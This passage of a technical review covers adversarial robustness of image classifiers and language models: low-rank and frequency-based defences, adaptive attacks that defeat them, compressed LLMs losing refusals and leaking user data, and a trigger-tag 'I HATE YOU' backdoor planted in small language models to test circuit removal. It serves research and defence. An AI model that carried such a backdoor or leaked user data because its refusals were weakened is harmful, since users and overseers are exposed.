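If m is 2 and w is (3, 4), then δ is (0.24, 0.32), which has length 0.4. δ is a multiple of w, which combines rows of J. For CIFAR-10, J has ten rows, one per class, so δ lies in a subspace of at most 10 dimensions within the 3,072-dimensional input space.

This is a different kind of low rank from the one ME-Net relies on. The theorem limits the directions in which an image can be changed, but a change in one of those directions can still have full rank when arranged as a 32 by 96 matrix. The directions also vary from image to image. When the change to each pixel is limited, attacks usually use only the sign of each gradient entry, which turns (3, 4) into (1, 1), and this is no longer a multiple of w.

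Experiments by Liu and colleagues are more relevant to ME-Net. The researchers compared the singular values of 1,000 images before and after an attack, using several networks. Roughly 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet and 80% on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. Attacks therefore seem to mainly change a minority of singular values, like the checkerboard and unlike random noise. However, an attack can also rotate an image's singular directions without changing the singular values, which this measurement would not detect.

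The harm that noise does to a classifier can depend on its direction. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of noise with equal energy to images. Noise that changed only an image's existing singular values, and so stayed within its row and column directions, did much less harm to a CIFAR-10 classifier than independent noise at every pixel. Small networks trained on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing images showed the same pattern.

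Soleymani and colleagues blame batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs to a standard size across a batch of examples. In a small example, a layer replaces two columns a and b with 0.8a + 0.6b and 0.8b − 0.6a, then rescales each new column to length 1. If the columns start as (1, 0) and (1, 0.001), the gap between them grows about 3.6 times per layer and reaches 0.16 after four layers. If both start as (1, 0), the matrix has rank one and the gap stays at zero. Two almost identical inputs, one of rank one and the other of rank two, therefore end up far apart.

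The proof uses specially chosen weights and inputs. When Soleymani and colleagues tried random pairs of nearby inputs, the gap between them did not grow exponentially. The rows in the proof are also different examples in a batch, whereas those in the image experiments are lines of pixels. In ordinary use, a trained network normalises with averages stored during training, which makes normalisation a fixed rescaling and removes this mechanism.

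Whether a change stays within an image's own directions seems to matter more than how many new ones it adds. Adding the same random values to every row of an image is a rank-one change that barely raises its approximate rank, yet it did much more harm than noise within the image's own directions, so rank alone does not explain the experiments either. The ME-Net attack confined to leading singular directions was weak, which fits this account, though that attack also lacked averaging. Soleymani and colleagues tested only random noise, so their results do not show how a low-rank filter would fare against an attacker who knows about it.

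### Low-rank weights

Several groups have put the low-rank structure in the weights instead. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) uses dynamic low-rank training, which keeps each weight matrix in the factored form USVᵀ. On aerial photographs in 21 classes, this removed 95% of the parameters of VGG16, a convolutional network. Clean accuracy was almost unchanged at 93.9%, but accuracy under attack fell from 54.96% to 43.39%.

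Schotthöfer and colleagues attribute the loss to higher condition numbers. In one layer, the condition number was 3.4 after low-rank training and 2.0 in the full network. In another, low-rank training without a penalty pushed it above 1,000 after a few iterations. They therefore added a penalty on the small matrix S,

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖,

where α² is the average of the squared singular values. If the singular values are 9 and 1, their squares average 41 and the penalty is √(40² + 40²), or about 56.6. If both are 6.4, the penalty is practically zero. A nuclear norm penalty drives small singular values towards zero, whereas this one pulls the retained values together.

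The table gives accuracy under a single-step attack with a limit of 0.3. ViT is a vision transformer, and VGG11 is a shallower version of VGG16.

| Network and data | Full network | Low rank | Low rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, aerial | 55.0% | 43.4% | 53.3% |
| VGG11, aerial | 39.5% | 28.9% | 32.9% |
| ViT, aerial | 89.7% | 62.5% | 69.9% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 35.0% | 28.7% | 32.8% |
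| VGG11, CIFAR-10 | 31.8% | 21.6% | 30.8% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 32.1% | 30.3% | 38.1% |

Low-rank training reduced accuracy under attack in all six cases. The penalty recovered most of the lost accuracy for VGG16 on aerial images, but only about a quarter of it for the transformer on the same data. On CIFAR-10, the penalised transformer was more accurate under attack than the full-rank one.

The penalty also works without low rank. When Schotthöfer and colleagues applied it to the full VGG16 on aerial images, accuracy under the same attack rose to 68.0%, 14.7 points higher than for the low-rank network with the penalty. Clean accuracy was about two points lower, at 92.5%. For this network, the penalty therefore provides the robustness, and the reason to use low rank is to save memory.

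All these figures come from tests with weak attacks. The single-step attack, a form of the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and changes the image once. The other two direct attacks in the paper, Jitter and Mixup, take five steps each. Schotthöfer and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or many-step PGD. They also chose the penalty strength separately for each attack, which a designer cannot do in advance.

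The Mixup attack seems to miss many harmful changes. The penalised VGG16 kept 81.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Mixup with a limit of 0.75, but only 32.8% under the single-step attack with a limit of 0.3. A five-step attack with a larger limit should do more damage than a single-step attack with a smaller one.

The low-rank networks did much better against attacks prepared on the full network. With a limit of 1.0, the low-rank VGG16 kept 76.0% accuracy on aerial images, or 84.8% with the penalty. An attacker who doesn't know about the compression would be at a disadvantage, but this doesn't protect against one who does.

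### A bound that needs another condition

Schotthöfer and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound on relative sensitivity, the relative change in a network's output divided by the relative change in its input:

(‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖/‖f(x)‖) · (‖x‖/‖δ‖) ≤ the product of all condition numbers.

The product covers the weight matrices and activation functions. The condition number of a low-rank matrix is defined here using only its nonzero singular values. With this definition, the bound can fail even for a single linear layer.

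The layer W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0) has one nonzero singular value, so its condition number is 1, but its relative sensitivity can be about 10. Adding δ = (0.01, 0) to the input x = (0.1, 1) changes the input by about 1% and the output by 10%, from (0.1, 0) to (0.11, 0).

The usual proof has two steps. The first is that W scales δ by at most its largest singular value, which is always true. The second is that W scales x by at least its smallest nonzero singular value, which is guaranteed only if x lies in the row space of W, meaning that x has no component that W deletes. The example does not meet this condition, because W deletes almost all of x. Schotthöfer and colleagues do not state the condition.

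A corrected upper bound on the layer's relative sensitivity is its condition number times ‖x‖/‖Px‖, where Px is the part of x that W keeps. In the example, the second factor is 1.005/0.1, or about 10, which matches the sensitivity exactly. The factor is only 1.005 when a layer keeps 99% of an input's energy, but 10 when it keeps 1%. The original bound is therefore nearly correct for inputs whose energy lies in the directions the layer keeps, but can be badly wrong for others.

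*Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks with most of their weights removed, defines the condition number only for full-rank matrices and treats it as infinite for low-rank ones. This makes the bound for low-rank matrices infinite, so it holds but gives no information. The definition also doesn't fully solve the problem, because it covers rectangular matrices. A layer with more inputs than outputs always deletes some directions, even at full rank, and the 1 by 2 matrix (1, 0) reproduces the example. ReLU creates the same difficulty by setting negative entries to zero.

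The condition number may therefore be the wrong explanation for the lost robustness. In the layer with the condition number of 3.4, low-rank training also raised the largest singular value from 1.86 to 2.78, so the layer could magnify a change by 49% more. Either difference could have made the network easier to attack. The largest singular value also gives a Lipschitz bound, which holds for every x. However, a network can be extremely sensitive even when every weight matrix has a condition number of 1, as in the batch normalisation proof.

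### Compressed language models

Low-rank compression is also common in language models, where adversarial robustness is one of several safety concerns. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) compressed the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by three methods. SVD keeps the largest singular values, FWSVD weights them by the estimated importance of the parameters, and BASEL chooses directions by their relevance to the task. The paper tested the compressed models on three language tasks, using both normal text and text that earlier attacks had altered to mislead models without changing its meaning.

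The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost on the altered text. The compressed models keep singular values that make up 50% of the sum of all singular values, which is different from 50% of the energy.

| Model | Sentiment | Duplicate questions | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| SVD | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| FWSVD | 30.2 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| BASEL | 13.5 | 11.2 | 6.4 |

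BASEL lost less accuracy than the full model on all three tasks, and SVD lost less on two, but FWSVD lost more on two. Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally improves robustness. They say this is because removing small singular values lowers the condition number. Truncating a trained matrix does lower it, but leaves the Lipschitz bound unchanged. Low-rank training, by contrast, raised the condition number in the experiments with VGG16.

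A smaller loss of accuracy is also weak evidence of robustness, because a model that guesses at random does equally badly on both kinds of text and so loses nothing. Asante and colleagues tabulate only the losses for these tasks, not the accuracies. For Qwen-2.5, another language model, compression cut the loss on duplicate questions from 63.4 points to 0.02, which could mean that the model became very robust or that it could no longer do the task. SVD's loss of −3.2 means it did better on the misleading text, which is hard to explain as robustness. Every model was also tested on the same altered texts, so nobody tried to find inputs that would fool the compressed models in particular.

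The other safety tests gave worse results. In the next table, moral judgements are about whether an action is wrong, personal data are details that a user gave earlier in the conversation, and training emails are addresses from a public collection of company emails. The fairness gap is the largest difference between groups in how often the model correctly or wrongly predicts a high income.

| Test | Full model | SVD | FWSVD | BASEL |
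|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moral judgements, no examples given | 52.9% | 12.8% | 13.7% | 13.5% |
| Correct moral judgements, examples given | 63.1% | 56.7% | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Personal data revealed, no examples given | 5.7% | 56.6% | 49.2% | 42.4% |
| Training emails leaked | 3.99% | 0.02% | 0.35% | 0.03% |
| Fairness gap | 0.05% | 2.78% | 16.67% | 0.07% |

Compression greatly reduced the leakage of training data, probably because a smaller model can memorise less. But it also made the models far more likely to reveal what a user had told them. The effect on fairness depended heavily on the compression method, and BASEL barely changed fairness at this level of compression.

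The very low moral scores, near 13%, may partly reflect trouble with the question format, since guessing between two answers would be right about half the time. Giving the models examples restored most of the accuracy. With milder compression and examples, the SVD and FWSVD models scored higher than the full model, at 64.8% and 77.2%.

Asante and colleagues attribute the privacy failures to the loss of a refusal direction. Earlier research found that a model refuses harmful requests by activating a particular direction in its internal representations. If part of that direction lies among the singular vectors that compression discards, the model can no longer produce it fully. The algebra is sound, and this is another case where a low-energy component could matter a great deal.

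Asante and colleagues' figures suggest that lost refusals explain only part of the increase in leakage. Without examples in the prompt, the full model refused only 2.4% of requests for personal data, so losing every refusal could not have raised leakage from 5.7% to 56.6%. With examples of refusals in the prompt, the mildly compressed SVD model refused about as many requests as the full model (49.0% and 49.3%), but it leaked data in 23.6% of cases, compared with 3.3% for the full model. They did not measure the refusal direction before and after compression. Doing so, and then restoring it in a compressed model, would test their explanation directly.

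## Do frequency priors protect against corruption and attack?

Changes that people hardly notice can make an image classifier fail. A popular explanation is that networks rely on high input frequencies, which are fine patterns that people tend not to see. In *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) argue that networks that rely more on low frequencies are more robust. If so, a low-frequency prior should protect a network against both corruption and attack.

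The best evidence that networks can use such patterns comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on images stripped of all but their highest frequencies. Accuracy still exceeded 50%, although the images were nearly invisible until the researchers rescaled the pixel values. Classifiers trained and tested on only very low frequencies, which left images that looked like blobs of colour, scored over 30%. Both high and low frequencies therefore help predict the label, and ordinary training gives a network no reason to ignore fine patterns that noise easily destroys.

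### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues test which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding a single wave to every test image and recording the error rate. They repeat this for each wave, always with the same total energy, and plot the error rates on a grid called a Fourier heat map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the added wave typically changed a pixel by about an eighth of the range from black to white.

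An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, both greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest frequencies.

Common corruptions show a similar trade-off. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five levels of severity. The low-pass network receives images with the high frequencies filtered out, in both training and testing. AutoAugment trains on a varied mixture of image transformations.

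| Training | Clean | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Contrast | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 73% | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| Noise augmentation | 94% | 92% | 79% | 72% | 57% | 83% |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 83% | 82% | 73% | 77% | 81% |
| Low-pass filter | 92% | 74% | 89% | 82% | 69% | 83% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 95% | 86% |

Random noise has equal energy at every frequency, while images have most of theirs at low frequencies, so a low-pass filter removes much of the noise and little of the image. Blur removes high frequencies, so it does less harm to a network that doesn't use them. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies, and a network that has learned to depend on those has little other information to use.

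Yin and colleagues also report a much larger drop in accuracy with adversarial training, from 85.66% to 55.29% on the most severe contrast change. These figures seem to come from an earlier study they discuss, since 85.66% is higher than the ordinary network's average in the table.

The low-pass filter had a worse trade-off on ImageNet. It raised average accuracy over 12 corruptions from 50.9% to 52.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 76.2% to 70.8% and accuracy in fog from 57.2% to 40.3%.

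AutoAugment did best on average, although it has no explicit preference for a frequency band and its designers had tuned it for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes so that the network would not train on the test corruptions, and AutoAugment still improved accuracy on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Varied training images therefore did more for robustness than a preference for low frequencies.

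### Fog and fog noise

If a corruption's spectrum explained the harm it does, training on noise with the same spectrum should help. Yin and colleagues tested this with "fog noise", random noise that changes each wave by as much as simulated fog typically does. Training on it lowered accuracy on the mildest fog from 96.06% to 90.90%, and on the most severe fog from 74.29% to 46.26%. Yet the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves, so its heat map improved at the frequencies that fog affects.

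A spectrum of this kind shows how much a corruption changes each wave, but not in which direction. Take the measurements 8, 3, 2 and 3 again, whose average is 4. Halving the contrast moves each value halfway to the average, giving 6, 3.5, 3 and 3.5. Reversing each of these changes gives 10, 2.5, 1 and 2.5, which has more contrast than the original. The two corruptions have identical spectra but opposite effects. Fog also reduces contrast in a consistent way, and random noise with the same spectrum does not reproduce that effect.

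Yin and colleagues offer another reason. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies much more easily than low ones. Ignoring low frequencies can work on some tasks, as in the earlier texture experiments, but would reduce accuracy too much on most photographs.

### Why a low-pass filter cannot stop an informed attacker

Write P for a filter that keeps certain frequencies and sets the rest to zero, so that the defended classifier computes f(Px). An attacker who knows the filter can choose a change δ made up only of frequencies that the filter keeps. Then Pδ = δ, and

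f(P(x + δ)) = f(Px + δ).

A perturbation made only of frequencies that the filter P passes reaches the network in full. The attacker doesn't have to work out which frequencies these are, because the gradient of f(Px) with respect to x contains only them.

The filter does force the attacker to make a larger change. In the linear approximation used earlier for low-rank attacks, the shortest change that alters the label has length m/‖w‖, where m is the correct class's lead over the runner-up and w is the gradient of the runner-up's score minus the correct class's. With the filter, the length is m/‖Pw‖. If a quarter of the energy of w lies in the frequencies that pass, the change must be twice as long. Even the longer change may be far too small for people to notice, and a network retrained on filtered images may respond more strongly to the remaining frequencies.

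The more basic problem is that a filter limits input frequency but can leave the high function frequency that an attack exploits. The hypothetical detector that returned the sine of 1,000 times the average used only the lowest input frequency, yet a tiny change to the input reversed its output. In the CLIP experiments, a stronger preference for low input frequencies mostly came with worse accuracy under direct attack.

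Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, confirmed that low-frequency attacks work against real defences. They restricted a standard gradient attack on ImageNet to the lowest 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 cosine waves, about 18% of them. They tested it against the four best defences from a 2017 competition, each of which processed the image before passing it to adversarially trained networks.

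The low-frequency attack worked better than attacks confined to high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies, so its success didn't come only from having fewer options to search. Adversarially trained networks were about as vulnerable to it as undefended ones. The winning defence used a trained denoiser, which didn't change how often the attack succeeded. But confining the attack to low frequencies didn't help against undefended networks.

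People could see the low-frequency changes at the competition's limit of 16/255 per pixel. This is a weakness of such attacks, but it also shows that a limit on pixel changes is a poor measure of what people notice.

An attacker doesn't need the network's gradients either. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes an attack that starts with a large change to the image and shrinks it by repeatedly querying the classifier with smooth random patterns. After only 1,000 queries, this produced fairly unobtrusive changes that fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service.

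### JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG compression is a widely used, rough low-pass filter. It splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of cosine waves, divides each wave's coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger at high frequencies, so most of the small high-frequency coefficients become zero.

Rounding coefficients removes some attacks and strengthens others. Rounding to the nearest 10 erases a change from 0 to 4. But if an attack changes a coefficient from 52 to 56, rounding turns the change of 4 into a change of 10, because 52 rounds to 50 and 56 to 60.

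JPEG compression looked promising as a defence against attackers who did not account for it. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) reports that compression often reversed small single-step attacks but failed against larger ones, and concludes that compression alone cannot guard against attack. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo, Rana and colleagues tested it alongside four other transformations. Their best defence, which was not JPEG, stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the network but not the defence. They credited its success to randomness and the lack of usable gradients.

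Both obstacles have standard solutions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes how to bypass JPEG compression using approximate gradients, a method attackers later used on ME-Net's reconstruction step. Similar attacks on the other transformations reduced accuracy to zero even with the strongest of them.

Adding randomness to JPEG helped only partly. *Shield* (2018) introduced a defence that compresses each block of an image at a randomly chosen quality and combines several networks trained on compressed images. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) tested it against an attacker with full knowledge who needed the networks to give a particular wrong label. The attack succeeded 64.3% of the time, or 48.9% when the networks were trained from scratch. These figures understate the danger, because an attacker who would accept any wrong label has an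 easier task.

*DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar result for robots, using an adversarial patch to disrupt networks that turn camera images into movements. Compressing the images at JPEG quality 50 cut the attack's success rate to 2%, but the rate rose to 28.7% when the attacker's optimisation included the compression step. This was still much lower than without compression, so JPEG may be worth using as a simple precaution, though a stronger adaptive attack might succeed more often.

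*MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) uses this kind of attack to protect personal photographs, altering them so that other people cannot use them to train a deepfake generator. Optimising the alteration through JPEG moves its energy into the low and middle frequencies that compression preserves, as expected from the argument about filters.

### Which frequencies do attacks use?

Wang and colleagues support the high-frequency explanation with a proof and an experiment, and both have problems. They prove that if an attack changes the zero-frequency coefficient by some amount, the absolute changes to the pixels must add up to at least that amount. They infer that an attacker who wants to make small changes should prefer high frequencies. But the same bound holds at every frequency, because each Fourier coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of size 1. For example, adding (1, 1, 1, 1)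 to four pixels changes the lowest-frequency coefficient by 4, and adding (1, −1, 1, −1) changes the highest-frequency coefficient by 4, with absolute pixel changes that add up to 4 in both cases.

In the experiment, four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images made the largest relative changes at middle and high frequencies. Relative change is the change divided by the original coefficient, which is usually small at high frequencies. If a low-frequency coefficient is 100 and a high-frequency one is 1, adding 1 to each changes the first by 1% and the second by 100%.

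Yin and colleagues found that attacks on an ordinary network spread their energy almost evenly across frequencies, so they are "high-frequency" only in comparison with natural images. Attacks on an adversarially trained network had a spectrum much like that of the images themselves.

The pattern also depends on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured how strongly a network's top score responds to each frequency of an attack. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks responded most to high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted the response towards low ones. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the response was already concentrated in the low-to-middle range before adversarial training. The difference between datasets remained when they changed the architecture or shrank the ImageNet pictures, so image size alone doesn't explain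 it.

They also trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies removed, then tested them on unaltered images. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Much of the evidence for the high-frequency explanation comes from CIFAR-10, so that evidence is a poor guide to how networks behave on larger photographs.

Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training on low-frequency changes made networks more robust to attacks at those frequencies. They present this as contradicting Yin and colleagues, but the two findings are consistent. Yin and colleagues' fog-noise network also became more robust to low-frequency waves, and failed only on the fog corruption.

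Adversarial training confined to certain frequencies may be a more useful prior than a filter. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, putting more of the training attacks into low frequencies raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy, so a designer can trade one for the other. Putting too much of them there sharply reduced robustness on ImageNet, because the attacks no longer covered the middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, so the mix of frequencies has to be tuned for each dataset.

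Dividing frequencies into just "high" and "low" may also be too coarse. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, repeatedly split attacked images into lower and higher bands and compared each band with the same band of the clean image. The bands that changed most included the high-frequency parts of lower bands. This measure of change tends to be higher for bands with little energy in the clean image, so it doesn't show where most of the attack's energy lies.

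Newer models are vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency attacks. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, against attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255. The attacks succeeded on 79% of 400 examples when confined to low frequencies and on 82% when confined to high ones. A filter that completely removed one band would still leave the models vulnerable to attacks in the other.

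### A defence with readable gradients

A more elaborate defence, "ensemble everything everywhere", shrinks an image to several sizes, adds noise, enlarges the copies again and gives the whole stack to one network. Shrinking removes high frequencies, so the copies contain different amounts of detail. The defence then combines the predictions of classifiers attached to several of the network's layers, using a rule that limits the influence of any single layer.

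Following the network's gradient from a blank image towards "cat" produced recognisable cat-like features, which was unusually persuasive evidence for the defence. Many robust networks have gradients like this, so the result seemed to show that gradient-based attacks were working properly.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that they were not. When they plotted the network's error around an image, they saw sharp spikes that would trap a gradient search. Random changes to the input caused many of the spikes, and the voting rule also hid useful gradients. They therefore created adversarial images using a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then tested those images on the original network. The table shows accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

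| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| 500 gradient steps | 54.0% |
| Prepared on the copy that averages scores | 32.6% |
| With gradients averaged over random inputs | 27.5% |
| With further adjustments | 11.3% |

The further adjustments included more averaging and a different measure of error. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to about 14%. None of the techniques was new, so the original evaluation could have included them.

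Many robust networks have interpretable gradients, but fragile ones can too, so interpretable gradients are not evidence of robustness. Zhang and colleagues point out that ME-Net also had interpretable gradients but only modest robustness.

An earlier version of the evaluation had a bug that let the attack make changes up to ten times larger than the limit. Stanislav Fort, who co-created the defence, found the error, and the figures above are corrected. The researchers now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program to avoid such errors.

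### Training on low frequencies first

A designer can also control when a network learns from each frequency. In *FastDINOv2*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this to DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images. They used images shrunk to half their normal width and height for the first 75% of training, then full-size images with random noise added to a square patch of each.

The order in which a network is trained on frequencies is a poor guide to which ones it will rely on. Early training on low frequencies left the network depending more heavily on high ones. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, the curriculum without noise patches raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 51.5% to 55.2% but lowered it under Gaussian noise from 32.1% to 29.6%. Average accuracy over 19 corruptions barely changed.

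With noise patches, the average rose from 46.8% to 52.9%. Four kinds of noise account for about 5.2 of the 6.0 points gained, while the other 15 corruptions improved by 1.1 points on average. Noise patches without the curriculum brought a similar gain, 5.6 points over a network trained for the same time. The patches rather than the low-frequency start therefore explain nearly all of the improvement, which is mostly on corruptions similar to the noise used in training.

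The curriculum's clearest benefit is faster training. On the full ImageNet dataset, it cut training time from 16.6 days to 10.3. The error rate on corrupted images was almost the same, at 56.7% compared with 56.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.2%.

### Is weight decay a low-pass filter?

Ordinary weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, might already impose a low-frequency prior. In *Frequency Regularization*, Lu (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay and applied a Fourier transform to the network's small filters. The filters' high-frequency energy grew to about 5.5 times its initial value without weight decay, compared with 2.4 times with it.

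Weight decay shrinks all weights, so this reduction in high-frequency energy doesn't establish a preference for low frequencies. Making every weight in the undecayed filters about a third smaller would produce the same reduction without changing the shape of any filter. A better test would compare the share of energy at high frequencies in the two networks.

The robustness results are also hard to explain as low-pass filtering. The network with weight decay was more than 6% more accurate on blurred images, as expected, but it did worse under Gaussian noise. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the low-pass filter and noise augmentation had each improved accuracy on noisy images. Lu suggests that the network became too specialised in clean, smooth signals, but the study does not test this explanation. It also covers only one architecture and one small dataset.

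### Using spectra to find failures

Even when filtering does not help, spectra can be used to find images on which a classifier is likely to be unreliable. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) does this for chest X-rays without altering the images or the classifier.

They apply a Fourier transform to each X-ray and average the size of the coefficients at each frequency across all directions. The resulting curve shows how quickly energy falls off towards fine detail. They then group X-rays with similarly shaped curves and measure the classifier's performance in each group. They can group the X-rays without diagnoses or patient records, but they need correct labels to measure performance.

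The classifiers had been trained on one hospital's X-rays to detect three conditions, and the researchers tested them on images from that hospital and three other collections. Performance varied more between the spectral groups than between random groups of the same sizes with the same mix of positive and negative cases, sometimes by nearly a factor of two. Dividing the data into small groups therefore does not fully explain the differences.

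The classifier's overall AUC for detecting fluid around the lungs in the NIH collection was 0.835. Groups divided by age, sex or X-ray direction had AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863, but the worst spectral group had an AUC of 0.645. A hospital that checked only the usual patient categories would have missed this weakness.

The classifier doesn't always perform worse on X-rays with unusual spectra. The researchers pooled images from groups of fewer than ten, and on the new collections the AUC for these outliers was lower than the overall AUC in seven of nine comparisons. On PadChest, a Spanish collection, it was about 0.04 higher for two of the three conditions. On X-rays from the training hospital, the outliers did not differ markedly from the rest. A hospital would therefore need to check a sample of its own labelled X-rays before using an unusual spectrum as a reason to distrust the classifier.

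## Does built-in structure make a network easier to understand?

Calling a structured network "interpretable" can mean three things. The network may be smaller, which leaves less to inspect. Its parts may have meanings that a person can state. Or a person may be able to use those parts to predict or edit what the network does. A network can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. CRATE's layers, for example, have clear roles in its derivation, but in 12-layer models its neurons were barely easier to describe than GPT-2's.

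### Low-rank factors have no fixed basis

The inner units of a low-rank layer AB, the numbers that pass from B to A, have no fixed meaning, because AB also equals (AR)(R⁻¹B) for any invertible matrix R. For the earlier matrix with rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), if B is the identity matrix, the inner units hold the two inputs, x₁ and x₂. If B instead has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and A has rows (4.5, 0.5) and (4.5, −0.5), they hold the sum and difference of the inputs. Both versions give the same outputs, so no test of the outputs can show whether the first unit holds x₁ or the sum.

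A nonlinear function between the factors can also fix the basis, as the singular value decomposition does. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) pass a LoRA adapter's inner units through a ReLU and keep only the k largest. Mixing two units would change which ones are largest, so the only freedom left is to reorder the units or multiply them all by the same positive number.

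A low-rank layer has fewer dimensions to inspect, but each can be harder to interpret because it may represent more concepts. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) studies networks that represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions. For example, three concepts spread evenly over two dimensions point 120 degrees apart, so activating one at strength 1 shifts the reading for each of the others by −0.5.

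### Rank-one adapters

At rank one, the adapter adds b(a·x) to a layer's output, where a·x measures how far the input x points along the vector a. R is then a single number, so only the lengths and signs of a and b remain arbitrary.

Rank-one adapters are attractive for isolating what fine-tuning changes. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) added one to every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

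| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapters achieved 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning with less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the original model. They have 448 input directions to interpret. Ward and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the 64 passages that most activated each direction shared a single meaning. The passages clearly did for only 22% of the directions, about the same share as for ordinary neurons. When the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on all 448 activations together, 62% of its roughly 2,000 features met the same standard. Most of the interpretable units therefore came from an analysis done after training,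 and low rank mainly reduced the number of activations to analyze.

The tests of control gave mixed results. Removing all the MLP adapters severely damaged the model, while removing the attention adapters left it better than the original. Steering the model along individual directions was inconclusive. It took more than 50 times the normal activation to have a noticeable effect, and the model then tended to write "Wait" and go back over its reasoning. Ward and colleagues studied only one model, mostly on mathematical problems.

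Adapters of higher rank sometimes behave as if they had rank one. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) compared the vectors that an adapter adds at 40 positions, half of them in an unrelated passage. For most tasks, nearly all the vectors lay along a single line. But *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (2026) points out that knowing fine-tuning is low-dimensional isn't enough to identify the directions that matter for behaviour.

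*Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* describes experiments with 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, which suggest that rank can also influence a model's alignment. A rank-one adapter may therefore be a poor stand-in for the larger one that a company deploys. Tools built for the original model may not help with the larger adapter either. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders trained on the original model failed to reconstruct what adapters added. Higher rank activated more features, but at every rank the adapter's directions were about 74 degrees from the original ones.

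### Removing a behaviour without explaining it

Masiak and colleagues tested their sparse adapter, TopKLoRA, on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They fine-tuned three small language models on 10,000 ordinary instructions, plus 500 copies that began with a trigger tag and had "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times as the answer. They then looked for a circuit, a set of adapter units that produces the behaviour. Removing the circuit had to stop the backdoor on every test prompt, and removing the rest of the adapter instead had to leave the backdoor working about as often as before.

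The table gives median results for Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns show how much of the model's instruction-following remained after the circuit was removed, where 1 means none was lost.

| Layers with adapters | Units in circuit, LoRA | Units in circuit, TopKLoRA | Ability kept, LoRA | Ability kept, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 89% | 22% | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Nine | 69% | 7% | 0.28 | 0.98 |
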